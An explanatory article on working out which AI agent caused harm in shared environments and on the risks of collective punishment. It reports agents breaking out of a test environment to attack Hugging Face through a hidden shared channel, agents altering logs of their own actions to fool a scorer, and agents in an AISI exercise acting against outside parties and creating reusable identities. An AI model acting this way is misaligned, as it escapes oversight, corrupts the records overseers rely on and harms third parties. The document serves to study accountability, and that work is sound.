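# Attribution errors and collective punishment among interacting AI agents

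## The basic terms and a worked case

When several AI agents work in the same place and one of them does harm, someone has to work out which agent did it before deciding how to respond. They may blame the wrong agent, or penalize a whole group because nobody could identify the culprit. Suppose ten companies each have a coding agent working in the same codebase, the set of files that make up a piece of software. One morning, a module that one company's agent wrote overnight is gone. The change log lists a second company's agent as responsible. The log is usually right, but it has listed the wrong agent before, and it has also shown damage on days when there was none. The codebase's owner could suspend the listed agent, suspend all ten, or wait. The other eight companies can also read the log, and some of them will use it to decide whether to keep working with that agent.

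Most of this already happens, except perhaps the malice. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 coding tasks around developers who each send an agent into one codebase, often without knowing about each other. Some of the tasks called for incompatible edits to the same code. On these tasks, a single agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with both developers' requests satisfied both 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, neither aware of the other, satisfied both only 16% of the time, and the merged code usually met only one developer's request, even though nobody had cheated.

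Overlaps of this kind are common. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from coding agents, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 26.8% of the conflicts between such changes arose because one agent had updated a file that another had removed. Agents can also destroy data outright. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes an engineer who lost a database this way, though the engineer knew which agent to blame.

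That often can't be determined from logs. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines twelve weeks of records from a London startup where agents worked through people's accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub. From 3 October 2026, every change that a person or agent merged into the main version had an approval from an account other than its author's, as the company's rule required. But for 71 of those 263 merges, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted under the technical lead's account. Manji, who was the technical lead, had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, but had kept no record of which.

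In *They share a disk*, a developer who blogs as PHP Boy Scout (2026) describes running up to a dozen agent sessions that wrote to one disk. Files kept vanishing, and the developer could not trace the deletions to any session. The developer had in fact deleted the files by hand while trying to tidy up. An investigator who assumed that one of the agents was responsible would have blamed an innocent agent.

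### Agents, defection and attribution

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that takes actions in pursuit of a goal with little supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again. Agents interact when what one does can affect what another does or knows, so they can interact by reading and writing the same files, without exchanging messages. Two running copies of the same model count as two agents because each has its own context. Businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose, but agents working for different people did interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

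Defection means breaking a rule or withholding cooperation for one's own gain while leaving others worse off. "Gain" here means progress toward the goal the operator set, and doesn't imply anything about what the program wants. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents that competed for users' votes under a rule against deceptive product claims. An agent that made up a claim to win votes was defecting. Mediratta and colleagues' colliding agents were not defecting, because each was only carrying out its own developer's request. A log of deleted files will often look the same whether or not the agent defected, so identifying which agent did something doesn't establish that it defected.

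Attribution is the judgement of which agent, if any, caused a harmful event. Even when an agent's harmful acts are visible, it can be unclear who deployed it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the operator, who deploys the agent and holds the account, from the vendor, which hosts the language model. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account, while the vendor sees accounts and calls to the model but not what the agent did in the outside world.

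The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, followed this pattern. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent system. The company had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that one of its models was responsible, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The model had escaped from a test environment. Chocron and colleagues point out that nothing in the attack traffic led Hugging Face to OpenAI; the source became clear when the two companies' separate investigations converged. Hugging Face's chief executive then said that OpenAI had acted without malice. For days, Hugging Face had known that an agent was responsible,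 but not whose agent it was or whether anyone had meant harm.

The standard classification of attribution errors comes from work on cyberattacks between states. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) distinguish three types of error and give a real case of each.

- A false alarm is a report of a defection when none occurred. In 2018 the US Democratic Party's national committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the party's own Michigan branch had hired to imitate a Russian attack.
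- A missed detection is a real defection that goes unnoticed. The Stuxnet worm wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site for more than a year while the Iranians put the trouble down to bad parts, incompetence or sabotage from within.
- Misidentification means that a real defection gets blamed on the wrong agent. In 1998 the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into its networks to Abu Dhabi, attributed them to Iraq, and sent a strike team. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had done it.

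These errors hurt different parties. After a missed detection, the victim bears the loss, but no innocent agent is penalized. A false alarm can lead to a penalty when there was no offence. Misidentification is arguably the worst for everyone except the culprit, who goes free while another agent takes the penalty.

Some harm fits none of the three. Reid and colleagues describe outcomes that emerge from many individually reasonable actions and can only be correctly attributed to the whole set of agents together. A milder example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with its name. Every agent that came across the file then took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for four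 days. Blaming only o3 for inventing the list, or only Claude Sonnet for creating the file, seems incomplete.

### The donation game

Comparing penalties is easier with a model that assigns numbers to cooperation and defection. In the donation game, one player can give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Let b = 3 and c = 1. In the codebase, an agent might spend one unit of computing time checking that its change does not break a neighbour's code, which saves the neighbour three units of repair. When two agents each face this choice toward the other, the first agent's payoff is as follows.

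| | The other agent helps | The other agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent helps** | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| **First agent refuses** | 3 | 0 |

Refusing leaves the first agent one unit better off in either column. If the two never meet again and nobody else learns what happened, neither has a selfish reason to help, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. Repeated dealings change this, because an agent that refuses to help today can lose help it would have received tomorrow.

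Refusal is therefore both the defection in this game and the simplest punishment. Refusing a past defector lowers its payoff by 3 and raises the punisher's by 1. An onlooker has to know what the other agent did earlier to tell whether a refusal is punishment or cheating.

### Who punishes, and who pays

The agent whose module disappeared could punish the suspect directly, for instance by no longer checking its own changes against the suspect's code. This is punishment by the victim, whereas in third-party punishment the penalty comes from an agent that was not harmed. Ye and Steinhardt tested a system in which any agent in a shared environment could start such a penalty by reporting another for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, a single report made the environment permanently remove the accused agent. Third parties are useful when the victim is weak or will never deal with the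 culprit again, but they are further from the evidence and mostly act on someone else's word.

Collective punishment is a penalty that falls on a group because one member is known or believed to have defected. It takes three forms, which differ in what the enforcer aims at.

A deliberate group penalty is aimed at the whole group. For example, the owner of the codebase suspends all ten agents until the culprit is found, or fines all ten companies. Something similar happened in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an experiment in which agents worked on a machine-learning problem for days at a time. One agent noticed that its code had changed unexpectedly and suspected one of its subagents, the helper agents it had started. Later it told a whole batch of new advisor agents not to edit any files. *Relic* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. This was more a precaution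 than a punishment, but it likewise restricted every member of a class without establishing which member, if any, had been at fault.

A penalty by label applies to every agent that shares an attribute with the suspect, such as its model, developer or operator. For example, the owner might bar all agents that run on the suspect's model. Among AI agents, such a label can be informative because, as Reid and colleagues note, many copies of one design can have the same flaw. But the penalty also shuts out copies that have done nothing wrong.

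Incidental harm to others occurs when an enforcer penalizes one agent but cannot confine the penalty to it. For example, blocking a network address stops every agent that uses it. At Manji's startup, no agent had its own GitHub account, so suspending the lead's account to stop one agent session would also have blocked the lead and the lead's other sessions. Giving each agent its own credentials would prevent most of this harm, but it would not protect an agent from a deliberate group penalty.

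The laws of war forbid collective penalties on people, notably in Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949.

All of these penalties work less well as attribution gets worse. Baliga and colleagues start from the point that a penalty of 10 that reaches the culprit half the time deters about as well as a certain penalty of 5. If innocent agents are also wrongly punished, the gap between the expected penalties for defecting and for behaving well narrows further. Their model concerns states, and they did not test it on AI agents, but this part holds for anything that responds to expected penalties.

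Third-party enforcement depends more on attribution than a victim's own revenge does, because an agent that was not there can rely only on the verdict about who was responsible. Alliances, which are agreements to jointly punish anyone who attacks a member, need their members to reach the same verdict. Suppose half the members blame one agent and half blame another. When the first half punishes its suspect, the second half sees an attack on an innocent party and may feel obliged to retaliate.

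A single mistake of this kind can start an escalation in which each penalty provokes another. An agent that did nothing wrong doesn't know what the penalty is for, so it may treat it as a fresh attack and retaliate. The punisher may then take the retaliation as confirmation that the agent was guilty. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper, lists such "punishment cascades" among the failures to expect when agents share resources. Even a government with plenty of investigators can act on a wrong attribution, as shown by the strike team that went to Abu Dhabi because of three teenagers.

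### The worked case

The numbers in the example of the codebase with ten agents are fictitious, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Work proceeds in rounds of, say, one day each. In any round, at most one of the ten agents defects by destroying another's work to get its own change in.

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| One of the ten agents defects | 1 round in 10 |
| The log registers a defection that took place | 90% of defections |
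| Having registered it, the log names the culprit | 80% of detected defections |
| Having registered it, the log names one of the other nine agents at random | the remaining detected defections |
| The log reports a defection in a clean round and names one of the ten agents at random | 5% of clean rounds |

The table shows all three attribution errors. Defections that never reach the log are missed detections, entries that name one of the other nine agents are misidentifications, and reports in rounds without a defection are false alarms. Someone reading the log cannot tell a false alarm from a genuine entry.

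The 80% is the chance that the name in the log is correct, given that a defection occurred and the log recorded it. It differs from the probability of guilt, which is the chance that a particular agent defected, based on the evidence and the prior rates of defection. The probability of guilt also depends on false alarms, and comparing a penalty for the named agent with a penalty for all ten requires the full set of figures.

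Attribution is easier in this case than in most real systems. Before the log identifies anyone, there is no reason to suspect one agent more than another. Any culprit is one of the ten agents, which rules out causes such as a human moving a directory by mistake. The log's errors are random. Agents can't cause them by impersonating a competitor, and they can't file reports of their own.

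## Working out which agent defected

An investigator with a damaged codebase and ten possible culprits will usually start with the evidence that is easiest to look up. Account records link an action to a credential. Action logs list what happened and in what order, and transcripts, which contain the text an agent read and wrote, can show the reason for an action. If these records don't identify the culprit, the investigator can try to reconstruct the causes by asking whether the harm would have occurred if a given agent had acted differently.

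### Account and identity records

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. It identifies an agent only if each agent has its own and cannot use anyone else's. At Manji's startup, the agents worked through people's accounts, so the records could not be used to distinguish an agent's actions from its owner's. Giving every agent its own account fixes that problem, unless agents can open more accounts themselves.

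In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with the agents' internet access switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. One agent invented several online identities. An agent also left accounts behind with instructions for reusing them, and agents in later runs found and used them. Anyone who treated each account as a separate agent would have mistaken one agent for several, and several agents sharing an account for one. Agents that can easily create new identities are also harder to deter, because a penalty attached to an old account doesn't follow the agent to a new one.

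AISI could assign each of 19 unsanctioned actions to a run because it had the records of all 122 runs, which it searched with software and had experts read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The maintainer of the software project that one agent targeted had much less evidence, because they could see only the accounts.

A company may have records of what its agents did but not check them in time. OpenAI had the agents' records throughout the break-in at Hugging Face. But according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI talk, the company discovered that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

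### Action logs

An action log lists operations such as deleting a file or running a command, with the time of each and the account that performed it. The order of events can clear a suspect, such as an agent whose session ended before the file was deleted. But a log rarely shows why an agent did something.

Logs also need protection from the agents they describe. In the most serious of AISI's cases, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a larger example from the Hugging Face incident, which the investigators examined at OpenAI's offices. Many of the agents wanted to alter the records of their own actions, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, some had altered parts of those records, always on a small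 scale. Where the agents wrote down a motive, it was to fool an automated scorer rather than a human, but the altered passages would still have misled a human who relied on them.

The usual remedy is a log that agents can add to but not change. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes one in which cryptographic signatures make tampering detectable. A signature shows which key approved an entry, but not who was using the key or whether a signed message was true.

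### Transcripts and the Who&When benchmark

Transcripts come closest to explaining an action, but they are long, and a group of agents produces many of them. Researchers have therefore tried automated failure attribution, in which a language model reads the transcript of a failed group task and names the agent and the step at fault.

The standard test of failure attribution is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failures in which experts agreed on the responsible agent and step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes its two subsets. The algorithm-generated subset has 126 logs from teams that a program assembled. The hand-crafted subset has 58 logs from Magentic-One, a system whose agents have fixed roles. The hand-crafted logs are longer, averaging 29 steps compared with 9 for the algorithm-generated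 logs.

The benchmark has two scores. Step accuracy is the share of transcripts in which the model picks the step that the experts marked. Agent accuracy is the share in which the step it picks belongs to the right agent, even if that step is the wrong one. Agent accuracy can't be lower than step accuracy, and it is often far higher because an agent may act many times in one transcript. According to Liao and colleagues, random guessing picks the right agent 29.1% of the time on the algorithm-generated logs and 12.0% on the hand-crafted ones, and the right step 19.1% and 4.2% of the time.

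*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for recent models given only the transcript and a prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent, with Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, for comparison.

| Model | Algorithm-generated, agent | Algorithm-generated, step | Hand-crafted, agent | Hand-crafted, step |
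|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.67 | 50.79 | 82.14 | 35.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.90 | 46.03 | 78.57 | 39.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.14 | 42.86 | 67.86 | 28.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.08 | 52.38 | 67.86 | 35.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.90 | 50.79 | 57.14 | 25.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.98 | 7.94 | 60.71 | 7.14 |

The differences between the leading models are less certain than scores given to two decimal places imply. All the scores on the hand-crafted set are multiples of 1/28, so the set probably contained 28 transcripts. If so, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 in agent accuracy by a single transcript, and it named the right agent 23 times but the right step only 10 times. In the other 13 cases, it blamed the right agent for the wrong step. That may be enough to decide which agent to suspend, but the verdict will look weak if the agent's operator shows that the step was harmless.

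Gemma's scores are another reason to be cautious about agent accuracy. It named the right agent in 61% of the hand-crafted logs but found the right step in only 7%, barely better than chance. Perhaps some roles in Magentic-One are blamed for most failures, in which case a model can score well by naming those roles.

Every transcript in Who&When records a failure and has a label for the agent responsible. A model taking the test can therefore err only by picking the wrong agent, not by raising a false alarm or missing a defection. In the example of the codebase with ten agents, agent accuracy corresponds to the 80% chance that a real defection that reaches the log is recorded under the right agent's name. The benchmark has no counterpart to the false reports in 5% of rounds without a defection, or to the 10% of defections that never reach the log.

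The failures in these tests are also honest mistakes. The agents were trying to answer a user's question and went wrong, for instance by planning badly or inventing a missing fact. None broke a rule for gain and hid it. It isn't obvious whether the scores therefore overstate or understate how easy it is to identify a defector. Deleting a competitor's module is easier to spot than a slightly wrong search query. But a defector has a reason to make its step look ordinary, and no agent in these tests tries to do that.

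Zheng and colleagues also tested whether some models' internal activations contain information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input, to score every step in a transcript, and took the highest-scoring step as the answer. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, the best of three prompting methods found the faulty step in 14.29% of the algorithm-generated logs. The probe found it in 47.62%, close to the result from prompting Opus 5. Part of the probe's advantage over prompting Qwen may come from its training on transcripts with the faulty step marked, which the prompted model did not have.

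The same team then tried to get the information into the model's own answer. They identified parts of the network that attend to the faulty step and fed their signal into the parts that write the output. This raised Qwen 7B to 30.16% without any labels at the time of use. But Gemma 4B's agent accuracy on these logs was lower with the intervention (41.27%) than with the best prompt (60.32%). All seven models in this part of the study had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unknown whether Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar gap.

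### Causal reconstruction

A failed transcript often contains several errors, including some that another agent corrected and some that only passed on an earlier error. Who&When's experts looked for the decisive error, which Liao and colleagues define as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Finding it means answering a counterfactual question that an investigator of a defection also faces. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, tries to answer it in stages. It finds the point where the failure became visible, traces backward through the information that fed into it, and marks where that information first went wrong. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges for each whether correcting it would have made the task succeed.

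EMFA, running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached 74.14% agent accuracy and 32.76% step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs, and 66.67% and 50.00% on the algorithm-generated ones. Those figures are close to Opus 5's, although the two papers probably didn't use the same selection of logs. When GPT-4o chose the candidates directly, without the tracing, it got only 53.45% and 18.97% on the hand-crafted logs, so a good part of the result comes from the procedure.

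Errors are still hard to locate in long transcripts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, cite a finding from the original benchmark that step accuracy averaged around 15% on transcripts of 10 steps and fell to almost nothing near 100. Their method uses a graph of the whole transcript to propose a decisive error, then checks its neighbours in the graph by estimating how the outcome would change if the transcript were correct up to that point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead reduce how much of the transcript has to be read. Their filter, DuoTrace, learns what successful runs look like and passes on only the most unusual fifth of the steps and the steps around them. With the filter, GPT-5's agent accuracy over the whole benchmark rose from 44.6% to 62.5%, and the best combination reached 72.3% for agents and 50.0%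 for steps. Filtering for unusual steps seems risky against a defector, who could get past the filter by behaving normally in every respect but one.

In both EMFA and DCFA, a model estimates what would have happened. Running the system again with the suspect step changed is a stronger test. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark that allows this by providing 220 failures from three agent systems and a working copy of each system. Reruns raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, and in identifying the responsible agent from 65.9% to 66.7%. These gains are small for the effort involved. Language models also don't give the same output every time, so a task that succeeds on the second run might have succeeded without the correction.

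Better records made a larger difference. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had received. When Chen and colleagues reduced their own records to outputs alone, agent accuracy fell from 66% to 54% and step accuracy from 30% to 17%. They estimate that outputs alone are not enough for reliable attribution in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. For example, an agent that deletes a directory because another agent told it the directory was obsolete will appear to be at fault if the log omits that message. Keeping each agent's inputs is probably the easiest improvement for whoever runs a shared system.

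The TraceElephant scores above also depend on giving the investigating model the correct answer to the failed task. Without it, the scores were 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

Even with a complete record, someone must choose which agent to hold responsible. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Correcting the invention would have saved the task, so the first agent made the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the failure was still avoidable until the check. For failures that no single correction would fully repair, Wang and colleagues add the rule that the decisive error is the one whose correction would help most. Blaming the checker makes sense for debugging, because the check needs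 fixing. But if the first agent invented the fact deliberately, blaming the checker would penalize a careless agent and clear the one that cheated.

Experts who followed TraceElephant's rules still disagreed fairly often. Agreement between their independent first judgements was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

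### Dividing blame among several agents

When several agents contributed to a loss, an investigator can divide the blame instead of looking for one culprit. Suppose agents A and B each make a change to the same codebase, and everyone loses six hours of work as a result. How much each agent is to blame depends on what would have happened if one or both had acted properly. The table shows three possibilities, in hours.

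| Situation | Saved if only A acts properly | Saved if only B does | Saved if both do | Blame by marginal contribution | Blame by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent could have prevented the loss | 6 | 6 | 6 | A 6, B 6 | A 3, B 3 |
| Preventing it required both | 0 | 0 | 6 | A 0, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |
| A could have prevented most of it | 4 | 0 | 6 | A 4, B 0 | A 5, B 1 |

Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame for the damage it could have prevented by itself, with the other agent's behaviour unchanged. This simple counterfactual test goes wrong when agents act together. If either agent could have prevented six hours of damage, each is blamed for all six, which makes twelve hours of blame in total. If preventing the damage required both agents to act differently, neither is blamed.

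The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids both results. An agent's share of the loss is the average amount saved by correcting that agent, taken over every order in which the agents could be corrected one at a time. In the bottom row, correcting A saves four hours if A is corrected first and six if B is corrected first, so A's share is five hours. Correcting B saves nothing if B is corrected first and two hours if A is corrected first, so B's share is one hour. The shares always add up to the actual loss.

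Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found that an agent can sometimes reduce its Shapley blame by performing worse, which is a drawback if penalties depend on blame. In one of their simulations, an agent could override its partner's moves. The agent did best for the team when it had an accurate model of its partner, but that was not when its Shapley blame was lowest. They also proved that no method can meet four reasonable requirements at once: distribute the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, spare agents that made no difference, and never blame an agent more for doing better. Their own method distributes less than the whole loss and meets a weaker version of the last requirement. When preventing the loss required both A and B, it would assign each of them one hour of blame and leave four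 hours unassigned.

All of these calculations depend on how the agents behave, including in situations that didn't come up, and an investigator can only estimate this. The simplest approach is to treat a point estimate, a single best guess at each agent's behaviour, as fact. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' simulations, Shapley values computed this way typically gave an agent more blame than it deserved, and the excess grew with the uncertainty.

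They also tested a cautious version, named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. It calculates each agent's blame under every pattern of behaviour consistent with the evidence, then assigns the lowest result. As long as the true behaviour is among those patterns, no agent gets more blame than it deserves. However, the total blame assigned shrinks as uncertainty grows, and an agent that escapes blame has less reason to change.

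The simulations had two agents on a grid and four on a small graph. Ten agents would mean 1,024 combinations to evaluate, each requiring an estimate of how well the group could have done. Nobody can compute that exactly for language-model agents in a real codebase, so for now the results mainly show the risk of treating a best guess as established fact.

### Attribution when some agents are hostile

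Alqithami's accountability framework was tested in simulations where some agents actually broke the rules. Between 10 and 100 agents shared a limited resource or contributed to a common fund, and a fraction of them turned hostile from step 200 onward. The framework monitored the agents for changes in behaviour, estimated which agents' actions had influenced later ones, and ranked the agents by an approximation of the Shapley value. With 10% of agents hostile, its top-ranked attribution was correct 97% of the time.

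That is far better than any result on Who&When, but the 97% covers only cases in which the framework produced an attribution score, and the task was easier in several ways. The agents were small reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. A violation in the resource game was a request above a fixed threshold, so it was always clear whether one had occurred. The framework could also observe every agent behaving normally before step 200, and the simulation assumed that the log was complete and unaltered. Finally, ranking a hostile agent first doesn't identify the others, and a group of 100 contained ten.

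The median detection delay was 71 steps, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 177. Alqithami assumes that hostile agents can collude and provoke false alarms but cannot frame another agent by forging a log entry.

### Cases with no single culprit

OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 attributed the Hugging Face break-in to one of its models. By late August, Wijk and colleagues had found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had been communicating through a shared channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were instances of more than one model. Getting this far took a lot of work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions 37 pages from OpenAI and 91 from the outside investigators, to whom OpenAI had given more than a thousand transcripts.

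A few agents acted as coordinators and gave out assignments, and the agents who received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the same coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others.

With this many participants, it doesn't help much to ask what would have happened without a given agent. Removing almost any one of the 700 would presumably not have stopped the attack, so judging agents by marginal contribution would assign almost none of them any blame. A Shapley calculation, if anyone could carry it out, would divide most of the blame into tiny shares. The coordinators deserve larger shares, but it is hard to say how much larger, since another agent might have taken over the role. The setup also matters, because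 many of the agents that went looking for ways to cheat had a task that was impossible by mistake, and correcting the task might have prevented more harm than correcting any agent. AISI likewise acknowledges that its own choices partly enabled what its agents did.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to groups, and that a group can have dangerous capabilities that no member has alone. Agents in the Hugging Face attack cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, and used techniques other agents had shared. It is less clear whether the group made its members worse because, as Anderson notes, agents were unlikely to find the channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

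Anderson's other example is a hacking group that split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Someone who read any one transcript alone might clear the agent that produced it, because the harm is visible only when the pieces are read together. The human operator who split up the attack is responsible. In such cases the useful unit of attribution is larger than the agent, and may be the operator, the model or the whole run.

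### Comparison with cyberattacks between states

Government investigators have dealt with anonymous cyberattacks for decades, usually with less access to evidence than people investigating AI agents have. They may have the network traffic and the malicious code, but they can rarely read the attacker's working notes. Baliga and colleagues describe attribution as both technical and strategic, because the probability that a given adversary was responsible depends on the traces the attack left and on how likely that adversary was to attack in the first place.

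The 1998 Solar Sunrise intrusions, which the US Department of Defense blamed on Iraq, show how both kinds of evidence can mislead together. The traffic appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, but this showed only its apparent source, just as an account name shows only which credential was used for an action. Iraq also had a motive to attack US networks, because the United States was preparing for possible military action in support of UN weapons inspections there. Three teenagers were responsible, and Iraq's motive had nothing to do with them.

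An operator that keeps full transcripts of its AI agents has evidence that the Solar Sunrise investigators lacked, but other clues are weaker. Investigators of cyberattacks can look for a group's characteristic tools and habits. Copies of one model share most of their habits, so a distinctive style may identify the model but not the instance. Motive doesn't help distinguish between agents with the same task either.

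Prior suspicion still matters when agents have different histories. If one of the ten agents in the codebase had destroyed files before, an ambiguous log entry implicating that agent would reasonably be taken more seriously. But the suspicion would need to rest on confirmed defections. If it rested on earlier entries in the same unreliable log, one misidentification would make the next more likely.

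## Checking that punishment changes the agents' behaviour

Even when the codebase's owner identifies the right agent, suspending it or fining its company may not prevent the next defection. A penalty can reduce defections in four ways.

- Anticipation: the agent has information about the penalty before it acts, and avoids the offence. For a language-model agent, that information has to be in its context, for instance in its instructions or in a record of earlier rounds.
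- Training: developers lower the agent's reward after an offence and update the model, which makes the offence less likely in future. Deployed language models usually run with fixed weights, so this route does nothing until someone trains the model again.
- The operator's response: the company running the agent bears the cost, and changes the agent's model, instructions or permissions to avoid paying again.
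- Exclusion: the owner shuts the agent out, as Ye and Steinhardt's reporting system did.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists sanctions of several of these kinds, including negative rewards for agents that learn and trust scores that make a language-model agent less likely to get valuable transactions.

Deterrence means that the prospect of a penalty changes what the agent or its operator does. Exclusion can work without changing their behaviour, as long as the agent stays out. Most experiments on language-model agents test whether the agents respond to the prospect of a penalty, and the results are mixed.

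### Punishment in public-goods games

Economists often use a public-goods game to study punishment among people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play one. Four players each get 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 on balance, while the group as a whole gets back 1.6. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others contributed, and each token they spend on punishment takes three from the target.

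The table shows average contributions in the final round. The figures for people come from earlier published experiments.

| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
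| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

Different starting points explain part of the contrast. People had almost stopped contributing by the last round, so their contributions had a lot of room to rise under punishment, while most of the models were still contributing at least half their tokens. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model could have contributed 12 more tokens and its contributions still fell.

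Poor targeting probably matters more. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment, which gave nobody a reason to contribute. Only the 32-billion-parameter model clearly targeted low contributors. Teo treats the targeting results as tentative because they shifted with model size and wording. The experiment mostly shows what happens when agents choose whom to punish, so an owner who punishes only confirmed defectors might get a different result.

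Teo found almost no retaliation either. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. This is weak evidence about how agents act when they know who punished them, because punishment in the game was anonymous. The agents may not even have known they were punished. The sample histories in Teo's appendix list contributions and earnings but no punishments, and if agents in the punishment condition saw the same format, they could have noticed a penalty only as lower earnings, if at all.

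Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran nearly the same game on open-weight models from several families. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in two Qwen3 models that never punished. Here too, some models had no room to improve, including one of those two Qwen3 models, which contributed everything in every round.

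Larger models can cooperate very well when sanctions are available, but they rarely use them to punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without these sanctions. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times for every reward. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 and chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time, but it gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

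Some of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much worse. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time. In one explanation, it gave as a reason for contributing nothing that the other group had no enforcement. This suggests that o1-mini was anticipating whether it would be punished, and that a penalty might have worked if it had not been able to join a group without one. But because the agents chose their own groups, the experiment can't show how much the sanctions themselves raised contributions.

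### Prompts that make agents consider a penalty

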